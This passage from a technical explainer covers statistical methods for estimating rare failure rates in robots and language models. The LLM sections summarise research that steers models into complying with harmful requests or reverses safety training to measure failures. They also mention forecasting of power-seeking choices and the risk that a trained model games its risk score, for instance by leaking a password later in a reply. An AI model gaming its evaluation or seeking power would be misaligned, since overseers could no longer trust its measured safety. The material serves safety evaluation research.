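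Seo and colleagues observed this in a simple simulation of a car whose steering reversed at random on one step in five. They ran the simulation repeatedly to determine which trips could end in a forbidden zone. Without the penalties on unusual noise, their search produced many failures on trips where none was possible. The optimiser can also sometimes raise the judge's score without meaningfully changing the video.

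Errors in the probabilities have a similar effect. Some of the aircraft failures involved one aircraft suddenly climbing or diving towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots get an early traffic alert that the simulator left out. The search reported these cases partly because the model made them too likely.

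A search also cannot find situations that the model omits. When Seo and colleagues steered a driving model that had not been trained on collisions, it could not produce one. In one example, the other car vanished. The delivery company's search would likewise never find an open hatch, because its simulator has none. Suppose the simulator included hatches but gave them a probability of 10⁻⁷, when the robot really falls into them on 1 trip in 100,000. A search for the most likely failure would still report any single failure scenario with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ first.

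One response is to limit the search to plausible disturbances. In the test with the unreliable steering, the noise penalties removed most of the false failures, and the search still detected most of the real ones. But the penalties measure plausibility under the model, so they can't correct a model whose ordinary videos already break the laws of physics or add events that it never learned.

Engineers can also replay each failure in a better simulator. Beard and Baheri do this at the end of their search and reject failures that the more accurate simulator doesn't reproduce. If a second simulator had errors of the same size as the first but independent of them, only 1 in 32,000 of the false collisions would appear again in the replay. Replaying a failure on a test track with a dummy pedestrian is slower but more convincing, and a failure there is real regardless of Q. Found failures are therefore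 useful even when the model is poor, since checking a false alarm takes only time. Replay can't catch trips that the first simulator wrongly shows as safe, because only failures are replayed.

To find some of those, the company can search several different models and check every failure that any of them produces. Checking only the failures that appear in every model would remove more false alarms, but it would also discard a hatch that only one model includes. The company could also adapt the paired simulators that Lee and colleagues used to compare ACAS X with TCAS, by putting the same robot into two learned simulators and rewarding the adversary when the robot fails in only one. A real test can then settle each disagreement. But the models need different sources of data. In the earlier slippery-road experiment, all copies of the model made the same mistake, and simulators trained only on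 the company's recordings would all show pavement without holes.

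## Estimating failure rates too small to count

If the simulated robot fails once in a million trips, ten thousand random trips have a 99 percent chance of containing no failure. Engineers can still estimate the rate by making failures common in the simulator and weighting the results to correct for this, or by measuring how close ordinary trips came to failure and extrapolating from the closest ones.

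Both methods estimate the failure rate under the distribution that the trips come from. If the trips come from a simulator, that rate is Q(A), not P(A). The delivery robot's simulator has no open hatches, so even an exact estimate would be 10⁻⁶, when the true rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. In the inequality of He and colleagues, these methods reduce the sampling error but don't change either model term.

### Importance sampling

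Suppose the simulator puts black ice on 1 trip in 100,000, the robot hits someone on 1 icy trip in 10, and nothing else causes collisions. Q(A) is then 10⁻⁶, and plain sampling needs about 50 million trips to produce 50 collisions. If an engineer sets the simulator to put ice on half of all trips, about 50 collisions occur in just 1,000 trips. Icy trips are now 50,000 times as common as before, so each collision is weighted by 1/50,000. The estimate is 50 × (1/50,000)/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 14 percent.

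In general, the engineer draws scenarios from a sampling distribution S instead of Q and gives each one the weight Q(x)/S(x). This works because S cancels:

Q(A) = Σ Q(x) 1_A(x) = Σ S(x) × [Q(x)/S(x)] × 1_A(x),

where 1_A(x) is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. The last sum is the average weight under S, with safe trips counted as 0. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as S gives some probability to every failure that is possible under Q.

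The choice of S determines how much the estimate varies. The ideal choice, S*, draws only failures, in proportion to their probability under Q, so S*(x) = Q(x)/Q(A) for every x in A. Every weight then equals Q(A), and a single trip gives the exact answer. Nobody can use S*, because its formula contains the unknown Q(A), but S should be as close to it as possible. The relative error after N draws is √(χ²/N), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of S* from S. In the ice example χ² is 19, which gives the 14 percent relative error.

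In the braking example of the previous section, a collision has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the most likely collision is at u = 4 and w = 3. If the engineer moves the centre of the bell curve to that point, half of the sampled trips end in a collision. About 570 trips then give a relative error of 10 percent, while plain sampling would need about 350 million.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

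Often the engineer controls only how an episode starts, and the rest is random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that the best sampling distribution is then proportional to Q(x)√f(x), where Q(x) is the probability of start x in normal operation and f(x) is the probability of failure from that start. If one start is 100 times as likely to lead to failure as another equally common start, the engineer should sample it only ten times as often.

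To use this formula, the researchers had to learn f, but their best agents hardly ever failed. One of them, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict failures using records from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. To estimate the failure rate, their program draws a start from Q, keeps it with probability √f, and runs the simulation only from the starts it keeps. Running the network takes far less computation than running an episode.

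The predictor found a first failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in a driving game, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. It reduced the number of episodes less when estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover all the starts that lead to failure, while a search needs to find only one. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 in the driving game (14 times fewer), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 with the humanoid (34 times fewer).

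The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same ways as the more failure-prone ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the network gives a low value to starts from which the final agent fails. They could check their estimates against up to 20 million ordinary episodes because the true failure rates were high enough to count, but a rate of 10⁻⁹ would be too low for such a check.

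### Splitting

Splitting copies the runs that get closer to failure, without changing the simulator's probabilities. Suppose an engineer sets six levels of danger, the last of which is failure, and at each stage 1 run in 10 reaches the next level. The program starts 1,000 runs, copies those that reach the first level until there are 1,000 again, continues each copy with fresh randomness, and repeats this up to the last level. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the six fractions, 10⁻⁶. If the stages were independent, the relative error would be about 23 percent after 6,000 partial runs, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million full runs to match it.

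*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies this idea to text. A language model writes many replies in parallel, and at intervals the program uses the model's internal activity to group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in failure. It then gives each group about the same number of replies without changing the group's total weight. For example, it may replace a lone high-risk reply with a weight of 0.001 with ten copies that each have a weight of 0.0001. The researchers prove that the estimated failure rate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. Since every word still comes from the original model, they can reuse the same replies if they later change the definition of failure.

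### When the sampler misses a failure region

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose sideways gusts follow a standard bell curve, and the robot tips over if a gust from the left exceeds 5 (probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷) or a gust from the right exceeds 4.5 (probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶). An engineer who knows only about the left side centres the sampling distribution on a gust of 5 from the left. After 10,000 draws, the estimate is close to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, a thirteenth of the true rate, yet the error calculated from the spread of the weights is only 2.4 percent.

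The sampler would produce a dangerous gust from the right about once in 10²¹ draws. That draw would have a weight above 10¹⁵, and the estimate is correct on average only because of such draws. Until one occurs, neither the estimate nor its apparent error reflects the danger from the right. Plain sampling would be less misleading. It would probably return no failures, and the rule of three would turn that result into an upper bound that covers gusts from both sides.

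Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this example in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. In one of their experiments, the failure set had two important regions, but the cross-entropy method converged on only one. Its estimate was half the true value, though its apparent error was often below 1 percent. They warn that splitting can fail in a similar way, because all the surviving copies may descend from runs that were heading for the same region.

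### An upper bound from safe runs

Arief and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating an upper bound on Q(A). They replace the failure set with a larger set whose shape they know exactly, so the sampler can cover all of it.

To find such a set, they assume that if a scenario ends in failure, so does every scenario in which all the disturbances are at least as large. The braking example satisfies this. A trip with u = 3 and w = 4 is safe by 0.1 metres, so every trip on which both disturbances are smaller is safe too. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in a whole rectangle of scenarios. Six safe runs just inside the boundary, at u = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, limit Q(A) to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, about 12 times its exact value.

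With thousands of safe runs, the bound gets tighter, but the edge of the cleared area becomes so jagged that sampling is inefficient. The researchers therefore train a neural network to tell failures from safe runs, then make it stricter until everything it classes as safe lies inside the rectangles. The network can then err only by making the failure set too large. An optimisation program finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged set, and the result is exact because the network's boundary consists of flat pieces. Importance sampling from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each of these points, then estimates the set's probability.

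They tested this on a simulated self-driving car following another car, whose random accelerations made up 15 variables. The network reduced the number of bell curves from 5,644 to 42. According to their figures, checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ would take about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of plain simulation.

The assumption suits disturbances that vary in severity, such as the strength of a gust or how hard the car in front brakes. It can fail for disturbances that vary in timing. The robot misses pedestrians who step out early enough to cross before it arrives or late enough to walk behind it, and hits only those in between. Under the assumption, a safe run with a very late pedestrian would wrongly imply that the dangerous cases are safe too.

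### A bound that needs no assumption about the failure set

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) guard against missed regions without assuming anything about their shape. One of them works at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the method in three steps: find the region where failures seem likely, target it, and certify the failure rate.

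In the first step, a surrogate model learns roughly where failures begin. The program then draws a share α of its runs from that region and the rest from Q. Because S(x) is at least (1 − α)Q(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which rules out the enormous weights of the gust example. This makes it possible to prove an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − β for any failure set:

Q(A) ≤ m + √[2V log(2/β)/N] + 7 log(2/β)/[3(N − 1)(1 − α)].

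Here N is the number of runs, and m and V are the mean and variance of the weights, with safe runs counted as 0. (The theorem in the paper misprints the last term under the root, but the proof gives this version.)

In a test with a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, a million runs and β = 10⁻⁶ gave a bound of 0.0138 on the failure rate, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. The best estimate of the true rate was 0.0137. In a second test, on cruise control, the bound also tightened faster than with plain sampling, but the failure rate was about 0.008, and neither test's failure is rare by the standards of this subject.

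For very rare failures, the obstacle is the last term of the formula, which is about 8.6/[(1 − α)N] at 95 percent confidence. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes more than 8.6 million runs, however well the program targets the failures, whereas three million plain runs without a failure would be enough. A better formula could reduce the constant, but only the ordinary draws reach a region that the surrogate has missed, and the rule of three still limits the rate that can be certified from those draws. Targeting gives a more precise figure for the failures a company knows about, but bounding the unknown ones requires either plain draws or an assumption like that of Arief and colleagues.

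DNV also makes clear that the guarantee holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough.

### Language models made worse on purpose

Importance sampling is easier with language models than with robots because a language model provides the exact probability of each reply, from which engineers can calculate the weights. For replies to a fixed query, Q and P are identical if engineers test the same model that people use, with the same settings, but they differ once someone has to choose the queries.

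A single reply reveals little about a query's risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. One model complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once, but when it answered each 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them. To estimate such small probabilities with fewer replies, the researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, then weight the replies to correct for the change. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

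Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate back to where it is rare. They compare a model's next-word probabilities before and after safety training, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction to the training, past the original model, until failures become frequent. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate changes nearly linearly with the size of the shift. They measure the rate at one point on this line and calculate the slope from how quickly the probabilities of the sampled failures change there. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus a scan that takes little compute and needs no labels, they could estimate rates down to about 10⁻⁵. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

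They also tried ordinary importance sampling on the same outputs. It was more accurate for short pieces of code that could go wrong in only one way. For longer pieces, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model did not always produce every form of the failure. The blind spot in the gust example therefore occurs in practice too, and the researchers noticed it here only because they could compare the estimates with direct measurements.

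### Extreme value theory and near misses

Extrapolation can estimate a failure rate even when no failures have been observed. It needs a measure of how close each trip came to a failure and a reason, which extreme value theory provides, to believe that the pattern continues beyond the observed data.

The theory describes the largest of n independent draws. Sums of many draws tend towards a bell curve, and maxima have a similar law. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to any distribution as n grows, the probability that it stays below z must take the form

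exp[−(1 + γz)^(−1/γ)].

The shape parameter γ is positive for power-law tails and negative for many distributions with an upper limit. At γ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution, which applies to exponential tails and bell curves, among others. In the exponential case, a draw exceeds any value t with probability e^(−t), so it exceeds log n + z with probability e^(−z)/n. All n draws stay below that level with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. The formula lets an engineer describe a far tail with a few numbers, estimate them from the most extreme observations, and calculate the probability of something more extreme than any of those observations.

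Road-safety researchers apply this to near misses. A common measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course or speed, so a crash corresponds to zero. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of such measures, explains that counting near misses alone does not give a crash probability, so researchers fit the tail of the measure's distribution and extrapolate to a collision. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with sensor data from Waymo's cars, using the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles in conflict. Its risk estimates were reasonably precise, but some severe near misses fell outside the confidence intervals, which is a concern because the method is meant to predict even more severe events.

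The estimate is sensitive to chance variation in the counts. Suppose that in 10,000 real trips the delivery robot's time to collision falls below 1 second on 100 trips and below 0.75 seconds on 10. If the frequency keeps dropping tenfold with each quarter of a second, collisions happen on 1 trip in a million. But the count of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance, and the same calculation would then give 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ or 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip, a twelvefold difference.

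These trips are real, so the sample comes from P, at least as P was when the company recorded the trips. The weak point is now the assumed tail, because the curve may bend where the robot starts emergency braking or where pedestrians jump out of the way. Some failures also have no near misses. For example, the robot falls into every open hatch it meets, so open hatches never appear in the record of close calls.

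### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory to predict the worst query a language model will receive after release. A query can be risky even if the model handled it well in testing, so for each test query they calculate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, either directly from the model's word probabilities or by sampling many replies. They then convert p to a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.

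The next step is to rank the queries by score. For the ten highest, they compare the score with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the points lie close to a falling straight line,

log(share) = a × score + b,

with a negative. Among n queries after release, the highest score should be near the level that one query in n reaches. Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast of −(log n + b)/a.

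On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line puts the worst query in 100 at p = 10⁻⁹ and the worst in 1,000 at p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so the forecast for the worst query is 10⁻⁴ in 10,000, about 0.002 in 100,000 and about 0.017 in a million. A test in which the model never misbehaved can therefore predict misbehavior at a larger scale.

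The researchers tested this with requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line, and a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

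In a second set of tests, the model answered multiple-choice questions under many system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The researchers forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice, such as one that would increase the model's own power. The average error was 0.05 for the straight line and 0.12 for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n replies is harmful. This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

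Real deployments are far larger than these tests. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the paper on weighted ensembles. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to that number means going up more than a millionfold, while the longest extrapolation in the tests of the worst query was 900-fold. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same distribution. They note that the two can differ in practice, because attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

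### Where the forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace the error of this forecast to three main causes. One is chance, since the line goes through only ten scores and another sample would have given ten different ones. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model. It usually makes the forecast slightly too high, because the highest score in a sample is on average rarer than its assigned position on the line implies.

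Another cause is curvature: if the tail is heavier than exponential on the chosen scale, the true scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low, while a lighter tail makes it too high. The remaining cause is a rare, risky kind of query that occurs after release but not in the test. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low by however far the rare kind lies above it.

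In practice, the errors that make forecasts too low can outweigh those that make them too high. The researchers took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found forecasts too low only about a third of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues used queries that another language model wrote from the same instruction for each topic, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users.

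### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, their program repeatedly splits queries at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. It uses the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model can also become easier to predict by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a score.

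In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were of the most dangerous kind, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, which made the error itself about eight times smaller. Ordinary training to lower the risk reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In the other main experiment, an agent crossed a grid with occasional traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, which made the error itself about four times smaller. Ordinary training for reward did just as well there, at 15-fold, though correcting the remaining bias afterwards helped the new method more.

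Both experiments used artificial tasks. The first attempts on the toxic prompts from real users ruined the model's replies. A version that kept the model close to the original let it answer normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

The method requires scoring deployment-sized sets of queries during training, so it is worthwhile mainly when a company needs many later forecasts from small tests. The model might also learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in the reply than the score can detect. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer replies and found that the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies and the trained model in none. However, the training sets contained the dangerous kind of prompt, so the model had a chance to learn from it even though the small test sets usually lacked it.

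### Inputs unlike anything in the sample

Extrapolation fails when a dangerous kind of input is missing from all the data. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in a hundred million is of a kind that makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A million test prompts have a 99 percent chance of containing none of these, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred.

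A second model that refuses those prompts but otherwise behaves exactly like the first would get the same scores in 99 tests out of 100. In those 99 tests, no forecasting method could be right about both models, as with the two cities and their unrecorded hazards.

The limit law for maxima may well hold for the mixture of common and rare prompts, but it doesn't help here because the maximum starts to follow the right curve only once the sample is large enough to include the rare kind. In a smaller sample, the highest scores all come from common prompts, and extrapolating from them can give the wrong answer even if they lie on a straight line.

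Examining the network itself can reduce the dependence on samples. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. For example, if a catastrophe required twenty internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active on 1 input in 100, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary inputs would be enough to measure how often each feature is active.

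The difficulty is the assumption of independence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, notes that removing the correlations between a language model's internal values does not make them independent, and that the resulting error mostly causes overestimates for rare events. The centre's methods had not yet done better than importance sampling in its experiments. They also require a specified input distribution, so they would find a danger hidden in the network only if that distribution gave some probability to the inputs that trigger it.

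## Correcting the model with real-world tests

The company can estimate the real failure rate by running some trips both in simulation and in the real world, then using the difference in outcomes to correct the simulator's estimate.

A case here means the conditions of one trip, such as the route, the weather and the obstacles along the way. Let Y be 1 if the real robot fails in a case and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the outcome for the simulated robot in a copy of the same case. Averaged over real cases,

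P(A) = average of f + average of (Y − f).

The equation holds for any simulator, however inaccurate, because f cancels. Many quick simulations give the first average, and a few matched pairs give the second. Unlike the inequality of He and colleagues, the equation keeps the signs of the simulator's errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

Suppose the company counts a late parcel as a failure, which makes failures common. It simulates 10,000 real cases, and 9 percent of them fail. It also runs 200 of these cases, chosen at random, with the real robot. The robot fails in 24 of them, while the simulator predicts failure in 16, including 14 of those 24. The simulator therefore missed ten failures and predicted two that did not happen, so it underestimated the failure rate in these 200 cases by 8/200, or 4 percentage points. Adding this to the simulated 9 percent gives a corrected estimate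 of 13 percent, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 200 real trips alone would give 12 percent with a standard error of 2.3 points, and the company would need about 350 real trips to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

Both averages must use cases from the real world. If the simulator generates the cases, their frequencies may be wrong, and the error won't show up in the pairs. With real cases, the correction covers hazards that nobody has thought of. When the real robot falls into an open hatch, its simulated copy keeps rolling, and Y − f is 1. On average the correction therefore includes the 10⁻⁵ risk missing from the simulator, but a set of 200 pairs has only a 0.2 percent chance of containing a hatch.

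### Prediction-powered inference and SureSim

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) turned this correction, which it calls the rectifier, into a general method for calculating confidence intervals from a few exact measurements and many model predictions. SureSim, a system described in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to robots.

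SureSim simulates every case in a random sample and picks n of them at random for real trials. It assigns each case its simulated outcome. If the case also had a real trial, SureSim adds the difference Y − f, multiplied by the total number of cases and divided by n. The average of the resulting values is the corrected estimate. The method for calculating the confidence interval requires only known upper and lower limits on these values, so the interval is valid even for small samples. An older, two-stage version calculates separate intervals for the simulated average and the rectifier, then adds them, which usually gives a wider interval. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) later adopted the two-stage version for tests of fine manipulation.

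If the simulator is poor, the combined interval can be wider than one from the real trials alone. The company can't calculate both and report the narrower one, because that gives it two chances to be wrong. The hedged variant, SureSim-UB, divides the permitted error between the two intervals. At 90 percent confidence, it calculates the combined interval at 92.5 percent and the real-only interval at 97.5 percent, then keeps the overlap. The two error probabilities add up to 10 percent, so the overlap is valid at 90 percent confidence.

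Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One control program had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, the 90 percent interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. For π₀, a general-purpose robot model, the reduction was just over 20 percent. Adding simulations beyond about 5,000 made no difference, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

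The proof assumes that the paired cases and the extra simulations come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the paired objects were the toys, and the extra ones came from a repository of 3D models that the researchers had filtered for similar objects. The intervals are therefore reliable only to the extent that the filtered models resemble the toys.

### When a simulator saves real trials

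The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual cases. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related estimate that multiplies the simulated outcomes by an adjustable weight. With n pairs, k further simulations and the best weight, its variance is

[Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same case. With unlimited simulation, the company can therefore save at most a share ρ² of its real trials. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81 percent, but a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9 percent.

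Luo and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, measured how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. Their simulator rebuilt recorded scenes so well that the correlation ρ between simulated and real results was 0.995. As a result, 138 pairs of real and simulated results, plus 781 further simulations, were as informative as 807 real recordings. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, ρ was 0.07, and the simulator reduced the need for real tests by practically nothing. They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised ρ to 0.62. But the training used up a fifth or more of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6 percent. When SureSim was used to evaluate π₀ from only easy starting positions, the correlation was −0.05, and no version of the method did better than real trials alone.

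In practice, engineers don't know the best weight and have to estimate it from the same few pairs. *PPI++* (2023) does this automatically, and its analysis implies that the result is never worse than using real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only for large samples. When the data follow bell curves, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 pairs. With a weaker correlation, error in the weight adds more variance than the simulator removes. The usual confidence interval doesn't show this, because the calculated variance is always below that of the real-data estimate, even when the true variance is higher. Splitting the pairs into two halves, and using each to set the weight for the other, removes this bias but raises the threshold to 0.19.

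Learned world models can be accurate on average and still predict single cases badly. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six robot control programs, each run in the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.983. This is useful for ranking programs, but it compares six averages, not predicted and real outcomes of the same case. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports both kinds of accuracy. Its predicted success rates for seven programs were off by 4.8 percentage points on average. Across the 105 individual episodes, however, its percentages imply that the real robot succeeded nine times, and that the model predicted three of those successes and seven that did not happen. The correlation from these counts is about 0.25, so this model could reduce the number of real trials needed by at most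 6 percent.

A correction is still worthwhile if the model's errors are mostly in one direction. In *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a conventional simulator as the reference, ordinary world models often showed failed grasps as successes. The line fitted to their predictions implies a predicted success rate of almost 9 percent for a program that never succeeds. Matched pairs can remove such a bias when it is several percentage points.

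### The limit for rare failures

Suppose the company runs 1,000 matched pairs and the real and simulated outcomes always agree. By the rule of three, they may still disagree in up to 0.3 percent of cases, at 95 percent confidence. If the simulated failure rate is 10⁻⁶, the corrected upper bound on the real failure rate is 0.3001 percent. Almost all of that comes from the possible disagreement, which more simulations alone would not reduce.

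The company would need about three million pairs without a disagreement to bring the bound near 10⁻⁶. But each pair includes a real trip, and three million real trips without a failure would establish that bound on their own.

The simulator is of little more help if the company drives enough to measure the rate, because the more failures a simulator misses, the less it helps to measure them. Suppose it predicts every real failure except the hatches and raises no false alarms. It then predicts one real failure in eleven, so ρ² is 1/11, and it reduces the nine million real trips needed for a relative error of 10 percent by only 9 percent.

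*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) uses only rollouts, which are complete runs of the robot, instead of pairs. If k of n rollouts fail, the bound is the highest failure rate at which there would still be at least a 5 percent chance of seeing k or fewer failures. With no failures this is the rule of three, and with three failures in 1,000 rollouts it is 0.77 percent. The formula requires no assumptions about the robot's complexity, and no method of this kind can improve on it without adding artificial randomness.

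The bound holds in the real world if the rollouts are real trips or the simulator is exact. Vincent and colleagues also give a version for inexact simulators, in which the user states how far the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one and adds that amount to the bound. They suggest choosing the amount from experience or by comparing simulated and real runs. With 1,000 real runs for comparison, the company's bound is again about 0.3 percent.

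Real trips are even less informative about expected loss. Vincent and colleagues' bound requires a maximum loss. If an injury counts as 1,000,000 and is the worst possible outcome, 1,000 harmless trips give a bound of about 38,700 per trip. The company can get a tighter bound, 3,000, by multiplying the maximum loss by the 0.3 percent bound on the probability of any harm. Even that is far above the expected loss of 1.02 in the earlier example with crushed parcels and injuries.

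Choosing among several versions of the software weakens the bounds further. If the company tests 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest bound, that bound may be low only by chance. In the worst case, if each bound is calculated at 95 percent confidence, the confidence in the released version's bound is only 36 percent. To restore it to 95 percent, Vincent and colleagues calculate each bound at a stricter level, which is 99.74 percent for 20 versions. A version without failures then needs about six million trips, instead of three million, to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶.

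A simulator can therefore lower the bound on the probability of a very rare failure only if there is a reason to trust it in cases that nobody has tested. Agreement between simulated and real results in the paired tests is not enough.

### Simulation-gap functions

If a model's error varies smoothly between states, a model that is accurate at one speed and position may also be accurate at slightly different ones. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) uses this idea to bound a model's error at every state, including untested ones. Its simulation-gap function gives, for each state and control input, an upper limit on the difference between the model's predicted next state and the system's average next state.

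Their main example is a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The model consists of three simple equations for its position and heading. They use Gazebo, a detailed simulator with random noise, in place of the real robot, so the results don't yet bound the gap between the model and the real world. They choose test states so close together that every possible state lies within 0.017 of one. From each test state, and for each of 441 combinations of forward and turning speed, they run the equations once and Gazebo 1,000 times, with each run covering a hundredth of a second. An optimisation program then fits a function that lies above every measured gap between the equations and Gazebo, with an allowance for sampling error, and keeps the function's maximum as low as possible.

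Untested states need a further margin. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the model, Gazebo's average behaviour and the fitted function are all Lipschitz in the state, with constants that add up to L. If a state is within ε of the nearest test state, the gap there can exceed the fitted function by at most Lε plus an allowance for sampling error.

They then designed a controller that avoids the obstacles even if the equations are wrong by as much as the function allows. From one starting point, an earlier controller that ignored the noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new one had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The paper guarantees with 95.95 percent confidence that the average trajectory reaches its target safely, but this does not limit how often single runs fail. For single runs, 1,000 results without a collision again mean that the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent,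 and this bound applies only in Gazebo from that starting point.

The guarantee itself also has problems. The proof appears to establish its confidence level for each state separately, not for all states at once. The final limit on the position error is 0.112 per step, although the robot can move only 0.01 in that time. Putting the paper's constants into its own formula gives about 0.022, which is still more than twice that distance. Covering the states as finely as the paper describes would take nearly five million test states, and therefore over two trillion runs of Gazebo, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 8.7 hours of data collection. A robot with more than three state variables would need far more runs.

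Loss of grip breaks the smoothness assumption. Suppose the delivery robot's model is wrong by 1 millimetre per step on dry paving but by 50 millimetres on a wet metal plate, where the wheels slide. If the plate is 30 centimetres wide and the test positions are 50 centimetres apart, every test may miss it. The measured gaps then hardly vary, the estimated L is close to zero, and the method certifies an error of about 1 millimetre on the plate. If one test lands on the plate, the gap jumps by 49 millimetres between neighbouring positions. Because no finite L exists at a true jump, testing at half the spacing doubles the estimated L, and the margin Lε never shrinks.

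Averaging also hides rare slides. If the wheels lose grip on 1 step in 1,000 under the same conditions, a slide of 50 millimetres changes the average next position by only 0.05 millimetres. The gap function could be correct about the average and still allow the robot to slide into the road.

### Finding where the model is most wrong

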